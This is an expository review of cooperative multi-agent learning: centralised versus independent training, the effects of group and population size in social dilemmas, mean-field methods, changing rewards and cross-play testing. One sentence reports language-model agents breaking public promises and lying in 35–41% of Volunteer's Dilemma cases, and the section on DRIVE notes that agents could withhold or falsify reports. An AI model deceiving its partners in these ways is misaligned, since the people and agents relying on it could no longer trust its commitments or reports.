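In 2020, most new cooperative algorithms used central information, and researchers widely assumed that independent learning was too unstable to compete. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tested IPPO, an independent learning algorithm, on 16 StarCraft maps. On the hard map "corridor" it won 80% of battles, while MAPPO, which uses central information in training, won 0%. On "6h_vs_8z" IPPO won 60% and MAPPO 9%. The MAPPO figures came from another team's paper, but IPPO also did substantially worse on several hard maps when Schroeder de Witt and colleagues gave its critic the full state.

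Much of IPPO's success seems to come from PPO's limit on how far each update can change the policy. This limit may keep agents from overreacting while their partners are learning, and performance was poor without it on the maps tested. Experiments with open-loop policies in 2023 also showed that many StarCraft battles require little reasoning about hidden information, so central information has little chance to help.

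Papoudakis and colleagues made a broader comparison, with nine algorithms on 25 tasks. Two pairs of algorithms are especially informative because each pair differs mainly in its critic. IA2C and IPPO use local critics, and MAA2C and MAPPO are their central counterparts. These are some of the best average returns over five training runs (higher is better, including for the negative scores):

| Task | IA2C (local) | MAA2C (central) | IPPO (local) | MAPPO (central) |
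|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest warehouse, four robots | 26.3 | 32.5 | 31.8 | 49.4 |
| Smallest warehouse, two robots | 8.2 | 8.4 | 20.2 | 21.2 |
| Speaker and listener | −12.6 | −10.7 | −13.1 | −10.7 |
| Foraging, four agents and three items | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| StarCraft, "MMM2" | 10.7 | 10.4 | 11.4 | 17.8 |
| StarCraft, "corridor" | 18.6 | 9.0 | 18.0 | 17.1 |

Central information helped most when robots saw little and got in one another's way. Papoudakis and colleagues point out that four robots easily block the warehouse's narrow passages, whereas two rarely do. Central information made almost no difference in foraging, where agents can do well by walking to the nearest food and trying to pick it up. On "corridor" it halved the return of one algorithm and hardly affected the other. The large gap between IPPO and MAPPO that Schroeder de Witt and colleagues reported on this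 map had disappeared, which suggests that much of it came from implementation and tuning.

The warehouse result is not stable either. In a later test with four robots, Cardei and colleagues found that IPPO did far better than MAPPO. Both algorithms scored much lower than in the earlier benchmark, so the two set-ups must have differed in more than the critic.

The other algorithms differ in more than whether they use central training. QMIX scored 0.3 in the four-robot warehouse, a hundredth of IPPO's return. But independent Q-learning, which has no mixing function, also scored low, at 0.7. Both learn action values from stored experience, and both trained for a tenth as many steps as IPPO. Papoudakis and colleagues think rewards in the warehouse are too rare for such methods to learn useful values.

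All these scores come from agents that share parameters. One network controls the whole team and receives each agent's identity number as an extra input, so that agents can behave differently. Sharing lets the network learn from every agent's experience, and it raised average returns in every environment except the matrix games. The average differences were small, but some tasks with rare rewards showed large gains. Sharing can hold back teams whose members have different abilities, and it requires an operator who can train all the agents together. An "independent" score obtained this way is weak evidence of how agents perform when they learn alone.

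### When a small study can tell

In *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate*, Atif, Atif and colleagues (2026) compared independent and central learning without neural networks, so that they could inspect every learned value. Two predators chased two prey on a grid either five or eight cells wide. On each grid, the researchers tested six settings, which differed in the animals' speed and whether moving used up stamina. They trained each combination of methods for 200,000 episodes from ten random seeds.

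An independent agent keeps a table of values for its own five actions in every state. A central team keeps one table for its 25 joint actions and learns from the team's summed reward, but its members still choose separately. For each of its own actions, a member averages the table's values over everything its partner might do, then takes the action with the highest average. In the lifting game, this rule fails even with a perfect table, because lifting averages $(5 - 10 - 10)/3 = -5$ and waiting averages about −3.3, so neither robot lifts. The researchers therefore added a version in which both predators carry out the best joint action in the table, which centralises action selection as well as learning.

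The ordinary central learners did worse as both predators and prey, and the difference was significant in 46 of 48 comparisons. Central predators needed up to 18 more steps to make two captures, and central prey survived for up to 24 fewer steps.

Central predators were no better coordinated either. Atif and colleagues count a pair as coordinated only if it passes two tests. It must capture more prey than its members' separate contributions would predict, and it must surround prey or close in on it together more often than random predators do. On the small grid, pairs passed both tests in two of 24 combinations of methods and settings, both with independent predators. No pairs passed both on the larger grid.

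Choosing the best joint action helped in one case, the small grid with fast prey and unlimited stamina, where it cut the time to two captures from 40.8 steps to 23.7. On the larger grid, it made predators 6–15% slower than ordinary central ones, probably because they had too little experience. On 80–94% of their visits to a state on that grid, they had never tried the joint action ranked highest in their table, compared with 14–27% on the small grid.

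On the larger grid, the results also depended on how the programs broke ties between actions of equal value. The usual program for independent learning takes the first such action in the list, whereas the central program picks one at random. With these rules and at equal speed, games between central teams lasted 5.5 steps longer than games between independent teams. When both programs broke ties at random, games between central teams were 5.6 steps shorter. The same change reversed the order in four of the six settings. The tie rule determined most of the moves because untried actions all start with a value of zero, which ranks high when most rewards are negative. The agents had nevertheless passed a standard check by beating opponents that moved at random. On the small grid, where the agents had tried most actions, the tie rule changed capture times by at most two steps.

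Capture time is also hard to interpret when both teams are of the same kind, because a short chase can result from either good predators or bad prey. This is how games between central teams could be shorter even though central learning was worse in both roles. Testing each method against both kinds of opponent removes this ambiguity.

One predator can catch prey alone, which limits what the experiment shows about cooperation. Central learning might do better in a task like lifting, where no agent can succeed alone. Much of the difference at equal speed also depended on extra rewards for approaching or avoiding the other team. Without these rewards, the difference shrank to at most 1.4 steps.

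### Is central training a realistic assumption?

Central training is the natural choice for a company that trains its own fleet of robots, because the company already owns the simulator and every policy. *Coordination and Communication in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Schroeder de Witt, 2021) explains that robots may have to act on their own sensors without exchanging messages, while a simulator can give the training program information that the robots will never have. A benchmark that withheld this information during training would pose a harder problem than the one the company faces.

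The assumption is much less plausible for agents with rival owners. If two companies ran delivery robots on the same pavements, they could train a central critic only by pooling their recordings and either sharing their policies or running them in a common simulator. They would also have to agree whose deliveries should count when training the critic. None of the comparisons above tests such a case, since one designer controls every agent on a team.

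CTDE agents also have difficulty learning after deployment. They no longer have the critic used in training, so they can't continue training as before if the pavements change. A single company could collect its robots' data and retrain them centrally if it has a good connection to them and an up-to-date simulator. Lyu and colleagues recommend local critics where central training is impractical or no simulator exists.

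Zhaikhan and colleagues offer an alternative that doesn't require agents to reveal their rewards to a central computer. At each step, an agent uses its own observation to update its belief, a list of probabilities for the possible states of the world, and combines it with its neighbours' beliefs. It acts on this combined belief, updates its critic using its own reward, and averages the critic's parameters with its neighbours'. Suppose three agents' own rewards would lead their critics to value a situation at 0, 3 and 6. Repeated averaging brings all three estimates to 3, the value for the group.

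In earlier work, agents exchanged beliefs many times before each learning step. Zhaikhan and colleagues prove that one exchange per step can be enough for agents to perform nearly as well as agents that know the true state, as long as the state changes slowly. Each agent also has to know how likely each of its observations is in every state, and messages must be able to travel between any two agents, directly or through others. They suggest uses such as sensor networks and maintenance machines.

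This removes the central computer, but the agents still have a common designer. They all try to maximise the group's average reward and report their estimates honestly. A delivery company that wanted rival robots to give way could send false estimates, and the averaging would spread them to the other robots.

### Who directs a team of language models

In most tests of language-model teams, the agents are copies of one model with one owner. The experimenter varies who directs whom and who may send messages. The term "decentralised" is also used differently than in reinforcement learning. Decentralised language-model agents often send messages to everyone, while decentralised reinforcement-learning agents often send none.

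Yang, Nourzad and colleagues (2026), in *COOP²*, compared three ways of organising teams of three and six. Agents worked individually without messages, followed a leader, or discussed their plans one after another in a chain. In the main task, they gathered resources and made tools. Valuable resources required better tools and sometimes several agents at once. Thinking and talking used up a fixed time budget. The average scores over five runs were:

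| Model | Team size | Individual | Leader | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3 | 809 | 267 | 182 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 691 | 230 | 35 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 3 | 147 | 39 | 29 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6 | 87 | 142 | 27 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 3 | 30 | 24 | 18 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 6 | 33 | 51 | 20 |

The strongest model, GPT-5.4, did best when its agents worked alone. Time was part of the reason, since six agents completed 68 steps individually but only 21 in a chain. But their score per step also fell, from 9.9 to 1.6. Yang and colleagues observed that agents in a chain tended to follow the earlier speakers and were slow to move on to more valuable resources. Discussion did stop these six agents from attempting jobs for which they lacked the tools or materials.

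A leader helped the two weaker models in teams of six but not in teams of three. With GPT-5.4-mini, the leader sometimes gave workers jobs they didn't have the tools to do. Scores varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 406 around the mean score of 809, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. A benchmark that didn't count the time agents spend talking could also rank the three arrangements differently.

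Yang and colleagues also built a version that starts a discussion only when a program predicts that the current plans will fail. In one run with three GPT-5.4-mini agents and a leader, this moved the team from gathering wood to making tools, and later to mining coal.

The best arrangement also depends on the task. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using nine models and 260 configurations in total. They gave teams and single agents the same tools and the same total number of reasoning steps, so each member of a team had fewer steps to itself. The table shows the single agents' success rate on four benchmarks and the relative change for three kinds of team:

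| Task | Single agent | Team without messages | Team with a leader | Everyone exchanges messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% | +75% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% | 0% | +9% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% | −1% | +6% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −50% | −42% |

Financial questions are easy to split between agents, because one can read company filings while another searches the news. The Minecraft tasks are short sequences in which every step depends on the one before, so they are harder to split. A single agent can make a stone wall by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, which used up steps without progress on the wall.

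Kim and colleagues report that teams whose agents exchanged no messages amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a leader. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused. The teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent did.

Kim and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to predict which arrangement would work best. Its prediction was correct for 87% of the configurations they had held back, although it explained only 37% of the variation in success rates. They conclude that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. On the office tasks, however, single agents succeeded 63% of the time and teams that exchanged messages still did slightly better. All nine models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger models may now exceed the 45% threshold on tasks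 where teams used to help.

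## How many agents take part

"The number of agents" in a test can mean three things. Group size is the number of agents in one interaction, such as the robots on one warehouse floor. Population size is the number of agents in the pool from which groups form. The number of simulated copies is the number of separate runs of the environment that a computer carries out at once, usually to collect training data faster. A program that runs 1,000 copies of a four-robot warehouse simulates 4,000 robots, but each robot interacts with at most three others.

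Most tests of cooperation use small groups. The standard warehouse benchmark has two to four robots. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) uses three language-model agents, because three is the smallest group in which something like a coalition can form. In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026), ten agents share one pool, and each also shares a smaller pool with a group of four.

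Some teams now in use are far larger. Anthropic said in September 2026 that about 950 Claude agents had found a new enzyme system in 21 hours of searching DNA databases, according to *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (CNN, October 2026). *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. These totals don't show how many agents exchanged results with one another, which determines group size.

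### Groups of up to 256

If a language model chose every move in a 20-round game with 256 players, one game would take 5,120 model calls. Willis and colleagues avoided this by asking each model for a complete strategy in advance. The model first described the strategy in words, then translated it into code that could play any number of games. Half the prompts asked for a "Collective" strategy, using words such as "altruistic", and half for a "Selfish" one. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote 9,216 strategies in total.

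The strategies played a public goods game with a multiplier of 2, a collective-risk game in which at least half the group must contribute to avert a disaster, and a common-pool game. In the common-pool game, each player takes a single or double share of a stock, and what remains grows back. The stock recovers fully if everyone takes a single share, but nothing is left if everyone takes a double share.

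The researchers first mixed each model's Collective and Selfish strategies in different proportions, in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256 agents. Larger groups did not always do worse. In the common-pool game, groups made up only of Claude's or GPT's Collective strategies scored well at every size. Gemini's strategies did well in any mixture in groups of 4, but with 64 agents even an all-Collective group reached only half the possible welfare.

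The researchers then simulated 512 users who copy one another. Each user picks a model and an attitude, and plays four games in randomly formed groups. The user then compares payoffs with one random other user and is more likely to copy that user's choice if it earned more. Occasional random changes keep every option available. These are the averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations:

| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
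|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Common pool | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

The gap between the two sizes remained large when the researchers made users more or less sensitive to payoff differences, and when each user played 16 games per generation instead of four.

These percentages don't mean the same thing in every game. In the public goods game, welfare equals the share of players who contribute, so 4% means that almost nobody did. In the collective-risk game, a score of zero means that the group fell one contributor short, so a group of 64 in which nobody contributes scores 24%. The simulated groups of 64 did no better, at 23%. The simulated groups of four scored 57%, while a group of that size with no contributors would score 14%.

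### What changes along with group size

Willis and colleagues conclude that larger groups carry a greater risk of poor outcomes, but their comparison changes the players' incentives as well as the group size. In the public goods game, a contributor gets back $k/n$ of each unit they contribute, where $k$ is the multiplier and $n$ is the group size. With $k=2$, this return is 0.5 in a group of four and 0.03 in a group of 64.

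The other two games have the same problem. In the collective-risk game, a player who contributes gives up 1 point and earns 2 points if that contribution tips the group over the threshold. If each of the other players contributes with probability 1/4, one player's choice decides the outcome 42% of the time in a group of four, but only about once in 50,000 games in a group of 64. In the common-pool game, if a single player takes a double share from a full stock, the stock is at 84% of capacity in the next round in a group of four, but at 99% in a group of 64.

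A player in a large group also has less influence on what others do next, because the strategies react to how many players cooperated in earlier rounds. This reaction can depend on group size in ways the user might not expect. Willis and colleagues give the code for the strategy closest to the average of Claude's Selfish set for the public goods game. In the middle of the game, if everyone else cooperated in the previous round, this strategy cooperates with probability 0.5 in a group of four and 0.97 in a group of 64.

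Group size also changes the number of groups, since 512 users form 128 groups of four but only eight groups of 64. Small groups vary more in their make-up. If half of all users are Collective, about one in 16 groups of four will be entirely Collective by chance, but a group of 64 almost never will be. Willis and colleagues think these all-Collective groups help explain why cooperation survived at size 4, since their members earn a lot and other users copy them.

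The fall from 65% to 4% could come from any of these changes. In this study nothing separates them.

### Experiments with people

Economists had the same difficulty separating the effect of group size from the effect of individual return. Many believed that large groups are bad at providing public goods, an idea Mancur Olson made famous in 1965, but the individual return is often smaller in large groups too. *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision* (Isaac and Walker, 1988) varied the two separately in a public goods game, using groups of four and ten and individual returns of 0.30 and 0.75. Isaac and Walker raised the multiplier in the larger groups to keep the return constant. Larger groups contributed less when the return fell with size, but the study found no effect of group size alone.

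In *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994) extended the design from groups of four and ten to groups of 40 and 100. They could not seat or pay so many people at once, so most participants were students who logged in over several days and earned extra course credit. At a return of 0.30, the groups of 40 and 100 contributed more than the groups of four and ten. At 0.75, group size made no clear difference to contributions. When the return in groups of 40 fell to 0.03, contributions declined sharply over the ten rounds.

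The software counted a missed login as a contribution of zero, which could exaggerate the advantage of large groups. In the later rounds at a return of 0.30, up to 60% of decisions in groups of four were missed logins, compared with 35–45% in groups of 100. But three further groups of 40, which played for cash in a single session, contributed even more than the groups that played for credit.

Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues (2019), in *Public good provision by large groups*, connected four German laboratories so that up to 100 people could play for cash at the same time. They used much lower returns, which are more typical of large groups. With a return of 0.02, groups of 60 contributed an average of 11.1% of what they had, and groups of 100 contributed 13.4%. Doubling the return to 0.04 raised these figures to 20.2% and 22.8%. Raising the return by 0.02 therefore increased contributions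 much more than adding 40 people, which increased them only slightly.

These experiments hold the individual return $r$ constant as the group size $n$ changes. The group as a whole gains $k = nr$ from each unit contributed, so larger groups have more to gain from cooperating. Willis and colleagues instead kept $k$ constant and let $r$ fall as $n$ grew. An experiment that varies group size cannot keep both $r$ and $k$ constant.

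The working paper by Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues, *The Logic of Collective Action Revisited*, lists results for 13 combinations of size and return. Some of them happen to share a multiplier, so they can be rearranged to show what happens to people under the choice that Willis and colleagues made:

| Multiplier | Group size and return | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 20 people at 0.06 | 12.0% |
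| 1.2 | 30 people at 0.04 | 10.3% |
| 1.2 | 60 people at 0.02 | 11.1% |
| 2 | 8 people at 0.25 | 26.9% |
| 2 | 100 people at 0.02 | 13.4% |
| 2.4 | 40 people at 0.06 | 19.0% |
| 2.4 | 60 people at 0.04 | 20.2% |
| 3.6 | 30 people at 0.12 | 25.6% |
| 3.6 | 60 people at 0.06 | 26.0% |

With the multiplier at 2, contributions were half as large in groups of 100 as in groups of eight. Contributions hardly changed within each of the other sets, where the largest groups are at most three times the size of the smallest. Each row averages only eight groups, so small differences could be due to chance.

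Weimann and colleagues found that the gap $r - 1/n$ predicted contributions better than group size, the return $r$ or the multiplier in most of their analyses. Contributing stops benefiting the group when the return falls to $1/n$, so they interpret the gap as a measure of how obvious the benefit of cooperation is. Contributions were similar for 20 people at a return of 0.06 and 100 people at a return of 0.02, and the gap is 0.01 in both cases. In the public goods game of Willis and colleagues, the gap falls from 0.25 in groups of 4 to 0.016 in groups of 64. A drop in contributions would therefore be unsurprising even among people, although their contributions might not fall as low as 4%.

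Group size could affect people's willingness to cooperate, or only their expectations of what others will do. Gächter and Marino Fages (2023) measured the two separately and found similar types of preference across group sizes, so group size more likely affects expectations. A similar test would be easy to run on strategies written as code. An experimenter could place the same strategy in groups of 4 and 64, tell it that the same proportion of the others had cooperated, and compare its responses. Willis and colleagues tested responses to every possible history, but only in groups of four.

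Some tests of language-model agents already vary size and incentive separately. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) reports population size and group size separately, with groups of three to eight agents in populations of 12 and 16. Its main simulations use an individual return of 0.4, and further runs use 0.5 and 0.8. Asking agents what they expected of others increased cooperation at all three returns. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), agents made public promises and could then break them. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, one of its games, they lied in 35–41% of cases, and the rate showed no trend as groups grew from three to ten. The paper attributes this to the game offering the same kinds of opportunity to lie at every size. Neither study tests sizes as large as those at which Willis and colleagues saw cooperation collapse.

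### More groups of the same size

Population size can change which behaviour spreads even when every group stays the same size. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) studies a collective-risk game for six players. Each starts with 40 units and can contribute up to 4 in each of ten rounds. The group's target is 120, or 20 per player if split equally. If the total falls short, a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings with probability $p$.

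The researchers measured how much five language models earned in groups with different mixes of models. From these payoffs they calculated which model would take over if agents copied higher earners. In a population of six, which forms a single group, imitation favoured the model that contributed least, and groups failed more often. In a population of 30 that mixed at random, imitation favoured a model that contributed exactly its fair share when the risk was moderate or high.

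A constructed example shows why. Suppose $p = 0.9$ and one player contributes 18 instead of 20, so the group reaches only 118. The player who held back has 22 units left and the others have 20. After allowing for the likely catastrophe, the player who held back earns slightly more on average than the others in the group, 2.2 compared with 2.0. But if the population contains 29 fair contributors and one who holds back, a fair contributor has only a 17% chance of sharing a group with that player. Fair contributors then earn 16.9 on average, while the one who holds back still earns 2.2.

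This comparison isolates population size better than the earlier one isolates group size, but not completely. Huynh and colleagues point out that a larger population also changes how a new behaviour spreads by chance. The result for the population of 30 was also calculated, not observed in 30 agents playing together.

### Fixed resources and growing workloads

An experimenter who adds agents also has to decide whether to add resources or work for them. In the common-pool game of Willis and colleagues, the stock increases with the number of players, so each player can take as much as before. *Theory of Scene* (2026) instead increases the number of language-model agents sharing a pasture from 5 to 100 while keeping the pasture's capacity at 100 units. If half the pasture has to remain so that it can grow back, the amount each agent can take falls from 10 units to half a unit.

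All the standard methods did worse as the number of agents grew, and they had almost completely failed by 50 agents. This was partly because agents using two of the methods miscalculated their share. They asked for half the pasture, the amount a single harvester could take without harming it, regardless of how many others were harvesting. The paper's own method divides the sustainable harvest by the number of agents, and almost none of its agents took too much. Cooperation can therefore fall in larger groups because agents miscalculate, even if they are no more selfish.

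In common-payoff tasks, the corresponding decision is about the workload. *SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divided the data for 30 computing tasks among 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 agents. In the easiest ten tasks, one agent could collect a summary from each of the others, for example to find the largest number in a list. In the next ten, agents mainly needed data from their neighbours. The hardest ten, such as sorting the whole list, could require information from every agent. Agents communicated by direct messages, broadcasts or shared files. With three models, this made 1,620 runs.

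The strongest model, DeepSeek-V3.1, had an average success rate of 36.9%. It scored 61% in teams of two and 18% in teams of 100. On the hardest tasks, its success rate fell from 36% with two agents to zero with 50 or more. Agents often answered too soon. In one run with 100 agents, an agent answered after contacting only 28 others.

Three decisions in the design affect what these results mean. First, the total amount of data grows with the team, because each agent always receives about the same amount. This is a sensible way to model a company that adds agents as its workload grows, but it makes the task harder even without any need to coordinate. Liu and colleagues measured this by giving all the data to a single agent. The table shows the success rates of GPT-OSS-120B on the easiest tasks:

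| Amount of data | Single agent with all the data | Team with divided data |
|---|---|---|
| Enough for 2 agents | 96.7% | 82.0% |
| Enough for 10 agents | 76.7% | 51.3% |
| Enough for 50 agents | 33.3% | 18.0% |
| Enough for 100 agents | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The team's success rate fell by a factor of 8.2 between the first row and the last, and the single agent's fell by 4.8, so most of the team's decline would have happened without dividing the data. Coordination accounts for the remaining factor of 1.7. Liu and colleagues attribute the collapse to coordination rather than task difficulty, which fairly describes the gap between the two columns but not the fall within each. Dividing the data did more damage on the hardest tasks. With enough data for 50 agents, the single agent still succeeded 27% of the time and the team never did.

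The test also rarely includes enough data to need a large team. An agent's share of the data averaged 312 tokens (words or parts of words), so 100 shares come to about 31,000 tokens, and each model could read 128,000 at once. A company with this much data could often give all of it to one agent.

Second, every agent has to produce the complete answer. The success rate is the share of agents that are right, and Liu and colleagues call a run successful only if every agent is right. Such rules matter more as teams grow, as they did in the two-door task. If each of 100 agents independently has a 99% chance of being right, all are right in only 37% of runs. If one correct answer is enough and the team can recognise it, 100 independent agents succeed in 63% of runs even when each has only a 1% chance of being right. The Navier–Stokes team needed one proof that a computer could check, so its success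 doesn't conflict with the low scores of teams whose members must all agree.

Third, each configuration ran only once. DeepSeek-V3.1's zero success rate on the hardest tasks with 50 agents comes from 30 runs, one for each combination of ten tasks and three ways of communicating. If the runs were independent and equally difficult, 30 failures would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 10%. The overall decline in success as teams grow is clear, because many more runs across all team sizes support it. All three models date from 2025, so the team size at which they fail is a poor guide to the size at which current models would fail.

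### Replacing the other agents with an average

Experimenters who want to study thousands of agents can avoid simulating each one. A mean-field approximation replaces all the other agents with a summary of the population, such as the share who contribute or the distribution of robots over a warehouse floor. The usual procedure for self-interested agents is:

1. Guess how the population will be distributed at each time step.
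2. Find the best policy for one agent that faces this distribution.
3. Calculate the distribution that would result if every agent followed that policy.
4. Repeat with the new distribution until it stops changing.

With a mean-field method, the amount of computation no longer depends on the number of agents. If the procedure converges, it gives an equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing its own policy. For a team with a common goal, a planner looks for the shared policy that gives the best result, taking into account how that policy changes the distribution. In the public goods game, the equilibrium version predicts that nobody contributes and the planner version predicts that everyone does, so a mean-field result about cooperation depends on which version the researcher chose.

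Both versions assume that agents are interchangeable, at least within a few types. They also assume that other agents affect an agent's rewards and surroundings only through the summary, and that no single agent can noticeably change the summary. The public goods game satisfies the second of these three assumptions exactly, because a player's payoff depends only on the player's own choice and the share of contributors. But if one player can't change that share, the individual return is zero, which is close to the true value of 0.03 in a group of 64 but far from the true value of 0.5 in a group of four. The approximation therefore removes the incentive that the experiments with people showed to be important.

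The mean-field approximation also ignores chance differences between groups. Suppose every player in the collective-risk game contributes with probability 0.45. Under the approximation, exactly 45% contribute, which is below the threshold of one half, so the group always fails. But a group of four would reach the threshold 61% of the time, and a group of 64 about 25% of the time. A group of 10,000 would almost never reach it, as the approximation predicts.

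Large numbers help only if the agents' choices are sufficiently independent. Copies of one language model may misread a situation in the same way at the same time. If the correlation between any two agents' choices is $\rho$ and each choice has variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the average over $n$ agents is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{n} + \frac{n-1}{n}\,\rho\right).$$

With $\rho = 0.1$, the average over 10,000 agents varies about as much as the average over ten independent agents, so adding more copies would hardly make the group more predictable.

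The approximation is unsuitable when it matters which agent did something. A robot that blocks a narrow aisle stops everyone behind it, however well the average robot behaves. Reputation also requires agents to recognise individuals. In the mixed groups of Huynh and colleagues, one player who stopped contributing in the last round could make the whole group miss its target.

### Saying what stays fixed

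A result about the number of agents is meaningful only if the experimenter says what stayed fixed as that number grew. For the public goods game of Willis and colleagues, adding one condition to the original two would help to explain the fall in contributions:

| Group size | Multiplier | Individual return | Payoff per player if all contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 64 | 2 | 0.03 | 2 |
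| 64 | 32 | 0.5 | 32 |

If contributions stayed low in the third condition, the lower individual return could not be the whole explanation. If they recovered, the cause could be either the restored return or the 16 times larger payoff from full cooperation. Giving a group of four the same multiplier would not settle the question, because any multiplier above 4 would make contributing profitable for each player and remove the dilemma. Keeping the number of groups at 128 as well would require a population of 8,192.

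## Changing conditions and unfamiliar partners

In most benchmarks, the rewards, the map and the team stay the same throughout training and testing. In a working warehouse, people move the shelves, robots break down, and machines from another supplier may start working in the same aisles. An algorithm can come to depend on anything a benchmark keeps constant, and researchers can't detect this from its score.

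| What may change in deployment | What an algorithm can exploit if it never changes |
|---|---|
| The size of rewards | Designers can set bonuses and penalties to suit one set of payoffs |
| Which agents are present | Each agent can do a single job and count on the others for the rest |
| Delays and failures | Agents never need a plan for a message that doesn't arrive |
| The layout | Agents can memorise routes |
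| The partners | Agents can rely on conventions from joint training |

Lost messages are easy to add to the two-door task. When one agent tells the other its signal and both follow it, they earn 6 on average. Suppose two teams use this plan, but when no message comes, the receiver in the first team waits and the receiver in the second follows its own signal. As long as every message arrives, both teams earn 6 and testing can't distinguish them. If messages fail with probability $q$ and the sender doesn't notice, the first team earns $6 - 16q$ and the second $6 - 3.2q$. When one message in five is lost, the first team earns 2.8, which is less than it would earn by always waiting, and the second earns 5.36.

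### Rewards that change during training

Some cooperation algorithms let agents reward or penalise one another. These peer incentives must outweigh the gain from defecting, so how large they need to be depends on the game's own rewards. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when those rewards change but the dilemma remains.

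In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. A lone defector gets 0 and the other player gets −3. Under an existing method called MATE, players exchange tokens of a fixed value. If a token is worth 1, two cooperators end up with 1 each, while a lone defector ends up with −1 and the other player with −2. Cooperating is then better against a cooperator and no worse against a defector. But if all the original payoffs are multiplied by ten and a token is still worth 1, two cooperators get −8 each and a lone defector gets −1, so defecting is again the better choice.

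Altmann and colleagues' own method, DRIVE, has no fixed incentive. At each step:

1. An agent that did at least as well as it expected reports its reward to its neighbours.
2. Each neighbour subtracts the reported reward from its own recent average and sends back the difference.
3. The first agent adds this difference to its reward, and the neighbour subtracts it from its own. With several neighbours, the lowest difference counts.

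Suppose a lone defector reports 0 to a partner that has been averaging −3, and the partner replies with −3. This exchange swaps their payoffs, leaving the defector with −3 and the partner with 0. Cooperating is then the better choice whatever the other player does. If all payoffs grow tenfold, so does the difference.

The researchers compared DRIVE with MATE, inequity aversion and LIO, in which agents learn how much to reward one another. They used the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Coin and Harvest. In Coin, two or four agents collect coins for 1 point each, but an agent loses 2 points when another agent takes a coin of its colour. Harvest is a 12-agent version of the apple game Commons Harvest. The researchers trained each method 20 times, for 40,000 episodes per run. Rewards either stayed constant or followed one of four patterns: they grew steadily to five times their original size, shrank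 to about 2% of it, jumped to ten times and then rose in steps, or swung up and down and nearly vanished several times.

With constant rewards, DRIVE and MATE were the most cooperative methods in Coin and Harvest, with MATE slightly ahead in Harvest. With changing rewards, MATE maintained its cooperation in only one case, Harvest with steadily growing rewards, and in some other cases it did worse than agents without incentives. LIO maintained its cooperation only in four-player Coin. Three of the four patterns of reward change had no significant effect on DRIVE. Under the fourth, its cooperation dipped when rewards nearly vanished, then recovered. A benchmark with constant rewards would therefore have given little reason to prefer DRIVE to MATE.

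MATE also lost cooperation when rewards shrank. The calculation above doesn't predict this, because a token worth 1 is then more than large enough. Perhaps the tokens became so valuable compared with coins and apples that agents learned to pursue tokens instead.

The experiment tests a mild change, since every agent's rewards changed in the same way at the same time. Altmann and colleagues suggest that shrinking rewards could represent worn sensors, but sensors on different robots wear out at different rates. The agents also kept learning throughout, so the results may not apply to agents that stop learning before deployment. DRIVE also relies on honest reports, because a defector that doesn't report its gains can escape the penalty for a while, and a false reply can penalise an agent that cooperated.

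### Self-play, cross-play and held-out partners

Testing with unfamiliar partners usually starts from several separate training runs of the same algorithm, which differ only in their random seed, the number that determines all the chance events in a run. For a two-agent task, the procedure is:

1. Train one team in each of $S$ runs.
2. Test each team as trained. The average of these scores is the self-play score.
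3. Form mixed teams, taking the first agent from one run and the second from another. The average of these scores is the cross-play score.
4. Subtract the cross-play score from the self-play score.

If $J(i,j)$ is the score of a team with its first agent from run $i$ and its second from run $j$, then

$$\text{SP} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{i} J(i,i), \qquad \text{XP} = \frac{1}{S(S-1)}\sum_{i \ne j} J(i,j).$$

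Suppose two robots that meet in a corridor score 10 if they share a convention for passing and 0 if they collide. Of four training runs, two produce robots that pass on the left and two produce robots that pass on the right:

| First robot | Second from run 1 (left) | Second from run 2 (left) | Second from run 3 (right) | Second from run 4 (right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From run 1 (left) | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
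| From run 2 (left) | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| From run 3 (right) | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| From run 4 (right) | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The self-play score is 10. Only four of the 12 mixed teams share a convention, so the cross-play score is 3.3. The gap of 6.7 comes entirely from differences in convention. A small gap indicates good cooperation only if both scores are high, because robots that never leave their parking space do equally badly in self-play and cross-play.

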